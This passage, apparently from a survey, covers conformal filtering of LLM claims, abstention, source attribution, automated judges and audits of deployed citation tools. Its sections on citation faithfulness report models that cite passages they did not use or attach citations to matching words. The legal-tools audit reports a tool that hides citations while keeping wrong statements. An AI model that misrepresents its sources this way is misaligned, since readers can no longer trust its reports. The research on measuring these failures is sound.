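In another experiment, gpt-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses as plausible falsehoods, keeping only falsehoods it rated as ones it might have generated itself. The share of error-free outputs dropped sharply as the proportion of falsehoods rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%.

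Some of this drop occurs simply because the responses contain more false claims. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of missing each false claim, independently of the others. It removes every false claim from a response with two of them 96% of the time. With ten more, that falls to 0.98¹², or about 78%, even though the filter is just as good at catching each one. The experiment is also deliberately harsh, since an ordinary model's errors aren't selected for plausibility. It is closer to testing a system whose sources contain planted misinformation.

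Developers who expect such falsehoods can include some in the calibration data. This brought the success rate back to its target when the calibration and test responses contained the same proportion of them. When the calibration data contained too few, the success rate stayed below the target. Even with matching proportions, the stricter threshold left many more responses empty, because the scores did not distinguish the planted falsehoods from true claims.

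### Combining several models

If poor scores are the cause, better scores should help. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) have three open models rate each claim, and they combine the ratings because different models miss different falsehoods. Their new filter ranks the claims by confidence, multiplies the scores starting with the highest, and stops before the product falls below a threshold, which they set separately for each group of prompts. With a threshold of 0.5 and the earlier scores for the four Harrison claims (0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4), the filter keeps the first three and drops the fourth, which would lower the product to 0.31.

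They compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold and with Cherian and colleagues' adjustable threshold, held to a fixed target. The table shows each method's retention on the same responses, averaged over 30 trials.

| Responses and target | Single threshold | Adjustable threshold | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 80% error-free | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
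| Medical, 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies, 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

The combined method is clearly the best of the three, and it met its targets. It took 10 minutes to process 500 biographies, while the adjustable threshold took 27, because it doesn't generate repeated responses. Still, at a 90% target it deleted three quarters of a biography. On a third dataset, of questions written by experts, it kept 15% of claims at that target, only slightly more than the 13% kept by the single threshold.

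The single-threshold results are hard to reconcile with earlier tests. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half the claims in their biographies at an 80% target, while here the same method keeps 2%. The tests used different scores and text from different models, and one used 50 hand-checked responses. In Cherian and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, the recurrence score kept 24% of claims, but it also had a more flexible threshold than the one that kept 2% here. Retention figures are therefore useful for ranking methods within one experiment but poor for predicting how much a new system will keep.

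In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) use the filter for chains of reasoning that deletes a step along with everything that depends on it. With hand-made scores, this filter removed up to 60% of the true claims at strict targets. Training the scores to suit the filter raised retention by up to 141% on MATH and 61% on FELM, a benchmark of reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

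These are relative gains (going from 20% to 48% would be a gain of about 140%), and they are the best cases. The MATH test had only 202 problems, and GPT-5-mini solved 81% of them without a mistake. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 calibration problems, almost half of that dataset.

### Sampling whole responses

Emmenegger and colleagues avoid cutting up the text. For each prompt, Llama-3.3-70B writes 20 responses, and the system picks at random among those that pass a calibrated threshold. It also gives the option of abstaining a fixed weight of 10% before applying the threshold, with the 20 responses sharing the other 90%. The probability of abstaining when m of the 20 pass is

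0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m/20)

The system abstains 10% of the time even when all 20 responses are acceptable, and 53% of the time when only two are.

The experiments tested the method on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them and then rated the output. The share of outputs with an error stayed within the limit for both the method and a conformal filter used for comparison.

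On mathematics, whole responses had a clear advantage. At targets of 60% and above, the filter left many solutions without a correct final answer. The sampling method abstained more often, but the solutions it did return were more likely to be complete at high targets than at low ones.

On biographies, the result depends on how abstentions are scored. Among actual responses, GPT-5.4 rated the sampled biographies as more complete and more helpful than the filtered ones, and they contained more claims. When abstentions were included, the filter had the higher average. The filter removes claims from nearly every biography, whereas sampling gives full biographies of well-known people and abstains on many of the others. Someone who needs at least a date and an occupation for every name on a list would presumably prefer the filter.

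The sampled biographies that were not withheld were also slightly less likely to be error-free than the filtered ones. The guarantee permits this because it counts every abstention as correct. No people rated the outputs. The filter used for comparison deleted whole sentences instead of small claims, which may have made it look worse than the original version of the filter.

### Vaguer claims

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes claims safer by making them less specific rather than deleting them. For each question, a small Llama model gives 100 answers, and the method groups those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, it adds the groups closest in meaning one step at a time, and GPT-4o writes a statement covering the set at each step. Calibration then determines how wide the set must be for the statements to reach the target accuracy.

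The most specific answer to the question of where Pepi Litman was born was Kyiv. The next was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, followed by a major cultural centre of Ukraine. Each answer is safer than the one before it but less useful to someone who wants the name of a town.

On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method wasn't just producing indisputable statements. The small model knew few of the answers on SimpleQA, where its vaguer statements were far more accurate than the answers it still gave when it could abstain instead. Its less specific statements were also more accurate than GPT-4o's answers.

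However, the comparison somewhat favors vague statements. Jiang and colleagues matched a model that abstained on, say, 60% of questions with one whose statements covered 60% of its sampled answers on average. Both scales run from no change to no information, but the same percentage need not have the same value on each. Jiang and colleagues also changed the marking so that a vague statement counts as correct if it is relevant and consistent with the stored answer.

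The experiments measured the loss of information separately, by estimating how surprising each statement is to someone who has seen only the question. For example, "born in 1968" is more surprising than "born in the twentieth century". This measure fell gradually as accuracy rose, so a developer can choose a balance between the two, which isn't possible when a model can only answer or stay silent.

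The rewriting can also introduce errors. One of the researchers checked 53 vague statements against the sampled answers. The statements covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover, and 81% of all the answers they covered were intended. Calibration accounts for these errors on the short questions it was fitted to.

A trained version of the rewriter also improved the accuracy of individual claims from biographies, without needing 100 answers for each. But its training data came only from short questions, so the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to those biographies.

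### Prompts that change

If users start asking different questions, a developer can try to reweight the old calibration data. Suppose questions about rare drugs make up 5% of the calibration set but 20% of new prompts. Each of those calibration questions should then get four times its original weight. The developer can estimate the right weights from the new prompts, which need no labels.

Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating on easier medical questions and evaluating on harder ones. The table shows their results at a 90% target, for groups of responses with a low, medium and high risk of false claims.

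| Risk group | Error-free, unweighted | Error-free, reweighted | Retention, unweighted | Retention, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

After reweighting, every group met the target or missed it by no more than about a percentage point. Noh and colleagues describe the retention as comparable, but this is true only of the high-risk group. In the medium group, half of the surviving claims disappeared. At an 80% target, two of the three groups still fell short after reweighting, with 76% and 75% of responses free of error.

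In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues update the weights continuously as prompts arrive. They prove an upper limit on the gap between the actual and target error rates, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration samples grow. Their method outperformed earlier ones on medical questions, Wikidata facts and WildChat+, a new dataset built from real users' prompts. The guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's because the gap may be large early on, but it is more realistic for a public chatbot.

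Reweighting corrects only for a changed mix of prompts. It assumes that the model is as likely as before to be wrong on any given kind of question. It wouldn't have fixed the threshold that Chen and colleagues borrowed from GPT-4, because the errors were different even though the prompts were alike.

### Error rates and answer rates of current models

The filtering experiments mostly use older or smaller models, partly because labelling is slow. For recent models, the best evidence comes from tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions across many professional fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

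When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above that. Scores rose quickly in 2026. The firm gives each model's accuracy and index, and subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, so they may be off by about a point.

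| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither (mostly abstentions) | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

The two Gemini models in Artificial Analysis's early results show the trade-off between abstentions and errors most clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as the older Gemini 3 Pro, but it abstained far more often and made just over half as many errors. If Gemini 3 Pro had abstained only on questions it was going to get wrong, it would have had to abstain on about 22% of questions to reduce the share of its answers that were wrong to 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 29% while abstaining on about 23% of questions, which is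 close to the best possible result, although it is a different model and not a filtered version of Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's spring results but came third on the index because it answered nearly everything. A model with fixed knowledge has to trade answering more questions against being wrong less often, but better training can improve both from one generation to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and is wrong less often when it answers, because it knows more.

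In the newest results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54. Its accuracy is at most 66%, since it isn't among the top three on that measure. So it gives wrong answers to at most about 12% of the questions and leaves at least 22% unanswered or only partly answered. At most about 15% of the answers it gives are wrong.

That is a large improvement in one year, but it is an average on one set of questions, not a guarantee. The index also encourages only moderate caution, since deducting one point for an error amounts to a confidence target of 50%.

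The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model of that size can answer very few of the questions correctly, so it must have left most of the test blank.

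## Human and automated judgement of attribution to sources

A user who sees only the finished response usually has no reference answer to compare it with. Attribution gives the user a source to check for each claim. A guarantee based on attribution therefore depends on a person or program correctly judging whether each source supports its claim.

### How a system finds and cites its sources

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical setup that answers questions from Wikipedia.

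1. The developer cuts every article into passages of about 100 tokens and puts the article's title at the front of each.
2. When a question arrives, a keyword search picks the 30 best matches.
3. A neural network reorders the matches, and the system keeps the top five.
4. The system numbers these five passages and adds them to the prompt.
5. The model writes an answer and marks its statements with the numbers of the passages that support them.

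The model still writes by predicting the next word. The passages make supported words more likely, but the model can write something that none of them contains. It predicts the citation numbers the same way as the rest of the text. Some systems write the answer first and then look for matching passages, so their citations can't reflect where the answer came from.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues call their standard Attributable to Identified Sources. It starts from the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that readers can interpret once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, but "George Harrison was 25 years old" does not, because readers can't tell what time it refers to.

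A standalone proposition s is attributable if the system supplies a set of passages P along with it, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

According to P, s

Most sentences in a conversation depend on what came before. Rashkin and colleagues replace each with its explicature, a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions but needs no earlier text. In full, a sentence s in a context c is attributable if

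1. the system supplies passages P along with s,
2. a reader can interpret s in the context c,
3. the explicature e of s is a standalone proposition, and
4. a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, e".

If a user asks how old Harrison was and the system replies "the band was The Beatles", the reply fails condition 2 because it is unclear what "the band" refers to. "Have you heard that album?" fails condition 3 because a question contains no assertion.

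In the Harrison answer, the explicature of "He was 25 at the time" is "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out". The passage puts the release between his 25th and 26th birthdays, so a hearer who works out his age from the dates should affirm the claim. If the passage had dated the release only to February 1968, the month he turned 25, he could have been 24 or 25, and the claim would fail. The George Martin claim fails because the passage doesn't mention a producer.

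The definition permits reasoning of this kind but is less clear about how much background knowledge a hearer may add. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is 558 minutes, but "the 'Lord of the Rings' trilogy lasts 558 minutes" follows only if the hearer knows that these films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times refer to the theatrical versions.

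### How well raters agree

In practice, human raters must take the place of the generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad and had five of them judge each output in two stages. In the first stage, raters see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can interpret everything in the output. If they can, they then see the source and judge whether it supports all the information in the output. One unsupported detail fails the whole output, so the Harrison response would fail because of the detail about George Martin.

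Hiding the source at first makes raters stricter. People tend to be forgiving when they interpret each other, so a rater who could see the source would use it to work out an unclear pronoun.

The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict on attribution. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For two of the tasks, two of the researchers also rated 50 outputs each and discussed them until they agreed.

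| Output | Agreement between raters | Alpha | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a document | 89% | 0.76 | 78% |
| Conversation based on Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 | not measured |
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 86% |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | not measured |

The raters were fairly consistent, but on both tasks they agreed with the experts less often than with each other. The experts were usually stricter. For example, one answer stated that John Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756, while the matching sentence in the source gave only the surname. Only the raters accepted this. Raters and experts agreed just 60% of the time on whether a news summary was interpretable, which is about chance level by Krippendorff's alpha.

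The test detects large differences. When Rashkin and colleagues withheld the document from a model, raters judged 22% to 25% of its interpretable answers attributable to that document, compared with 87% to 88% for models that were given it. But the test also favours copying. A system that copied whole sentences from news articles scored 99%, while journalists' highlights of the same articles scored 54%.

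Careful rating is slow. Even after long practice, a rater took about 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer and more than four minutes to rate a news summary.

### What attribution rules out and what it allows

Attribution rules out claims for which the system can't show support, including many true ones, such as Ringo Starr's part on "Wonderwall Music".

A guarantee of attribution allows a system to repeat false claims from its sources. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation. A system that retrieves from unreliable websites could therefore fully satisfy the guarantee and still often mislead its users.

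The instructions to raters partly cover selective quotation. Suppose a source reports that the album charted in the United States but not in Britain, and the response says only, "According to P, the album never charted in Britain." This is literally correct, so it meets the formal definition. But raters are instructed to reject output that is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context, so a careful rater might reject it.

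Neither the definition nor the instructions cover sources that the system leaves out. Hurwitz and The Beatles Bible disagree on whether "Wonderwall Music" was the first solo album by a Beatle. A system that retrieves both pages but displays only Hurwitz's passes the test. If it displayed both, a hearer would hesitate to affirm "according to P" for either claim. A system can therefore raise its attribution score by showing less evidence.

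### Citation precision and recall

A long response may have dozens of citations, some good and some bad. Two averages are in common use:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements

Suppose the Harrison response cites the passage after its first, second and fourth sentences, but not after the third, which gives the age. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 67%. Two of the four sentences have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%, even though the passage also supports the age.

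Citation precision is easy to inflate. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby is in a coma in "The Choice". The model attached five citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months", the only information the user wanted. The five citations point to three passages, and if all three mention the novel by name, precision is perfect.

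Precision and recall can also be defined by comparing the sources a model cites with a list of those it should have cited, as Chaganti (2026) does in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*. Precision is then the share of cited sources that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model cites. Neither depends on whether a source supports the sentence next to it, which Chaganti measures separately.

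Citation support and source recall can change independently. Chaganti had a model with four billion parameters write cited briefs on 63 research questions. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%, but recall of the correct sources stayed at about 40%. More than half the sentences had no citation in any run, so the 58% applies to fewer than half of the sentences.

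### Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that confirms it, the answer looks the same whether it came from the passage or from the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on it. A model post-rationalizes a citation when it answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees.

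*ProvenAI* (2026) tests whether a model used a passage by removing it and checking whether the answer or its citations change. But the answer may stay the same because another passage contains the same fact. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change the fact instead. In the Harrison case, they would replace "1968" with a date such as "1993" in every retrieved passage and its title, then ask the question again. If the model answers 1993, it used the passages, and if it still answers 1968, it relied on memory. They discard answers that contain neither date.

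The test covered six open models, with 800 questions each. The share of claims that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest, and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models still attached citations to between 89% and 100% of these claims, about the same as for claims taken from the passages, so readers cannot tell from the presence of a citation whether the model used the source.

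These percentages depend on the size of the change. For one Qwen2.5 model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date might well have relied on the original passage, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models ignore their sources in ordinary use.

The experiment also shows the drawback of relying on sources. The models repeated the planted falsehood in at least 84% of the cases that Abbas and colleagues could classify. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave a more useful answer in about a quarter of all cases, reporting both the date in the passage and the date it remembered, and objecting that the source seemed wrong.

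Earlier experiments tested what leads a model to cite a passage, without changing the facts. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a large model built for retrieval, and added them to a different passage. When that passage was relevant but previously uncited, the model then cited it 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

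Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model cites when no words are planted. For passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited the same passages every time without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues had reported 55% for passages of this kind without such a control. For passages that the model had not previously cited, it essentially never cited them in the control, and the citation moved to the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets.

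So citations sometimes follow wording instead of meaning. It is less clear that the model was unfaithful because, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the planted words were in the passage. The model may also have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a source, and examines the model's internal computation instead.

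Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, an answer is attributable to a source if the source supports it, even if the model didn't use that source to produce it. That is enough for a reader who opens the passage and finds the claim there. Whether the model used the source matters more to readers who don't check, since they assume that the answer came from the model's sources.

### Automated judges

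A person takes a minute or more to check each answer, so people can't check every response before a user sees it and a program has to do it. Two types of program are common.

An entailment model is a fairly small neural network trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neutral. It takes the source and the claim together as input and outputs a probability for each label. Chaganti counts a claim as supported if the probability of entailment is at least 0.5.

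The developer has to choose how much of the source the judge model reads at once. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that reads the whole document with judges that read one sentence at a time and combine the results. In the Harrison passage, the birth date is in one sentence and the release date is in the other. Neither sentence alone entails his age, so a judge that reads them separately will probably reject a claim about his age that the passage supports.

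A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the source, the claim, and a request for a verdict or score. It can do date arithmetic and follow detailed instructions, but it usually costs far more to run, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt.

The experiment by Abbas and colleagues is also a hard test of entailment models. Every claim from memory contradicted the altered passages, so a good judge should have given these claims low scores. Abbas and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a higher score to a random claim from the passages than to a random claim from memory. Chance would give 50%, and the judge's rate was between 45% and 55%, depending on the model that wrote the claims. Three other entailment models did no better.

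Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That may happen in ordinary use, but here no cited passage contained the remembered value, so the judges more likely overlooked a wrong number in an otherwise matching passage. For one writing model, the average entailment score was higher for claims from memory (0.33) than for claims from the passages (0.21). Both averages are below 0.5, so the judge would also have rejected many claims that their passages supported.

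Language-model judges may do better, though the evidence is less direct. Chen and colleagues validated gpt-5-nano as their judge by comparing its labels with human ones. In *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark of models that read long documents with images, replacing GPT-5.2 with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B as judge changed the average citation score by only 0.1 points but raised the average score for correct answers by 4.3 points. How closely two judges agree can therefore depend on what they are judging.

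An automatic judge can also score well on average while making mistakes on individual claims. *TriQua* (2026) reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.90 between its automatic scores for 157 biographies and scores based on human labels. But a judge that wrongly accepts one claim in a biography and wrongly rejects another still gives that biography the right score. Such errors are harmless when comparing models, but they matter a lot when a system uses the judge to select which claims to display.

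### From judge error to displayed error

Suppose a system shows only the claims that its judge accepts. Let u be the share of claims that are unsupported, a the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and b the share of supported claims that it accepts. Then

unsupported share of displayed claims = ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and the judge accepts 10% of the unsupported claims and 90% of the supported ones. It then accepts 2 unsupported claims and 72 supported ones, so 2/74, or about 2.7%, of the accepted claims are unsupported. It also rejects 8 supported claims.

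The result depends on the writing model as much as on the judge. The table keeps b at 90%.

| Unsupported before judging | Judge accepts 10% of unsupported claims | Judge accepts 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |

A developer can't quote the judge's accuracy as the system's accuracy, and has to recalculate the system's accuracy whenever the writing model changes. Even if only 2.7% of displayed claims are unsupported, about 42% of responses with 20 displayed claims will contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors are independent.

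The developer also can't use the same judge to measure the result, because it has already accepted every displayed claim and would report no errors. Rewriting and resubmitting rejected claims makes this worse, because unsupported claims get more chances to pass. If an unsupported claim has a 10% chance of acceptance each time, it has a 65% chance of passing within ten independent attempts. Chaganti guards against this by using one checker to repair the text and a judge from a different model family to grade it.

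### How splitting changes the score

Judging a long response claim by claim requires a program that splits it into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was neither French nor a food critic.

| Claims after splitting | Share correct |
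|---|---|
| He was a mathematician | 100% |
| He was a mathematician; a philosopher; French; a food critic | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician; a philosopher and food critic | 0% |

To measure the effect on real text, Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models and split them into claims in several ways. They used the same judge to find the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Depending on the splitting method, the average share ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the number of claims per biography from about 20 to 44.

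Most of that range comes from one method, which extracts grammatical fragments and produces claims like "Rights are civil". Without that method, the averages lie between 33.0% and 35.3%. The method also changed the ranking, since GPT-4 came third with it and first with every other method.

Even the better splitters add errors, which the score then counts against the model that wrote the text. With one common method, GPT-4's score rose from 55.9% to 62.0% when Wanner and colleagues dropped claims that the original sentence did not support. A splitter can also raise the score by leaving out a false detail, so *DecMetrics* (2025) checks whether the pieces together entail the original claim.

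The effect isn't always large. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Correcting them by hand changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120. Splitting can also make a judge worse. On biographies, *CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting claims before an entailment check raised accuracy in three of four comparisons, but the scores became worse at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones in all four. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring claims depends on that ranking.

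Factuality scoring can give different results on the same responses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two runs produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Two authors checked 300 extracted claims by hand and agreed that 24 weren't claims. Changing the evidence available to the judge changed the scores more than changing the method under test, partly because a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one.

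The rule for scoring responses with no claims can matter most. The same study gave these responses a precision of zero. On one dataset, a method called FAITH scored 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when the study excluded those responses. Conformal filtering instead counts an empty response as a success.

### Consequences for statistical guarantees

Conformal filters and error limits for abstention both learn from labelled responses, so these problems affect both. The conformal theorem still holds with an unreliable splitter, provided the developer uses the splitter in the same way for calibration and for new prompts. But the theorem covers only the claims the splitter produces. If the splitter turns "George Martin produced the album" into "George Martin was a producer", the label is "true" and calibration misses the error. This is especially risky for a method like Emmenegger and colleagues',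 which scores the claims but shows the user the original prose.

A judge's mistakes can be corrected for if the developer knows how often it makes them. Suppose that tests with an automated judge establish an upper limit L on the share of answers the judge marks wrong. If the judge accepts a share a of the answers that are really wrong, then

true error rate ≤ L / (1 − a)

If L is 1% and the judge misses 10% of errors (a = 10%), the limit rises only to 1.1%. If the judge misses half of all errors, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. If the judge never detects a certain kind of error, such as a wrong year in a matching passage, then a is close to 1 for answers with that error, and more automated testing can't bound how often it occurs.

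To estimate a, the developer needs human labels on wrong answers or unsupported claims, which are scarce in a good system. Suppose raters find 50 unsupported claims, from unrelated responses, and the judge accepted 5 of them. The estimate of a is 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 20%. In the example with 20% unsupported claims, the developer could then promise only that at most about 5.3% of displayed claims are unsupported, instead of 2.7%. This bound also assumes that the raters are always right, but Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters agreed with the experts on only 78% of answers.

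## Audits of deployed systems that cite sources or promise accuracy

Buyers of a commercial search engine or research tool usually can't find out whether it has a judge or how often that judge is wrong. They can only send it questions and check the answers. Researchers have audited three kinds of product this way: search engines that answer in prose, legal research tools, and agents that write long reports with citations. Some sellers had advertised their products' accuracy, and a state attorney general investigated one of these claims.

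### Search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries each in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and questions taken from Reddit as soon as users posted them, so that no engine could copy answers from the thread.

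Thirty-four crowd workers judged the responses sentence by sentence, using Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. Three workers separately judged each of 250 responses, and any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time. The table shows citation recall and precision, with each sentence counted as one statement.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
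| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat rarely cited anything, while the other three engines averaged 65% recall, so the average across all four describes none of them well. Recall also depended on the questions. It was 63% for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia but 44% for the essay questions, so a seller could raise its score by almost 20 points by choosing which queries to test.

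The workers also rated how helpful each response seemed. Engines with more precise citations got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.96 across only four engines. A likely reason is that copying from a source makes a citation accurate even when the copied text doesn't answer the question. When the auditors asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources.

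*DeepTRACE*, a later audit by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft, included newer versions of three of these engines. Only 40% to 68% of citations supported their statement. This looks worse than in 2023, but the questions were harder and a language model did the judging, so we can't tell from the two audits whether the engines improved.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

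LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI tool delivers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, its main rival, claimed that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested both products and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. The set contains 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who saw only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85%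 of them.

An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any false information or cites a source that doesn't support a key statement. It counts as incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives no citation for a key statement. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
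| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but among complete answers, those from Ask Practical Law AI are about twice as likely to contain a hallucination. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to fail a test that allows no errors.

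LexisNexis could defend its promise because the promise covers the links, not the answers. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real opinion that someone else wrote. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be hallucination-free. After the audit, LexisNexis released a second version and said that its promise was "not perfection", but that all linked citations were hallucination-free.

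Other errors required legal knowledge to detect. Westlaw's tool described several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. It also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the statement first, then suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the safeguard leaves the error in place and makes it harder to check by removing the citation that could have warned the reader.

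The 202 questions are not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the percentages don't estimate the error rate in a typical law firm. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so including those did not inflate the percentages.

### Deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report from what it finds. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited the August 2025 versions of several of these products, using scripts that operated the public websites as a user would. They asked each one 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 were research questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

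For each response, the auditors paired every statement with every listed source and recorded whether the statement cites the source. GPT-5 judged whether the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the cited source supports the statement. A relevant statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, cited or not.

| Agent | Statements per report | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
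|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 142 | 79% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 53 | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 58% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 24 | 50% | 54% |

(The text of the paper gives 40% for Gemini's citation accuracy, which is where its headline range of 40% to 80% comes from.)

The figures for unsupported statements deserve some caution. A typical Perplexity report has about six citations, of which three or four are accurate. It also has about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of these lack support, only about one report in six contains a supported relevant statement. The citation and support figures can both be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge classed as irrelevant. The judge was GPT-5, and the reports written by GPT-5 scored best. On 100 test items, the judge's verdicts correlated only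 moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

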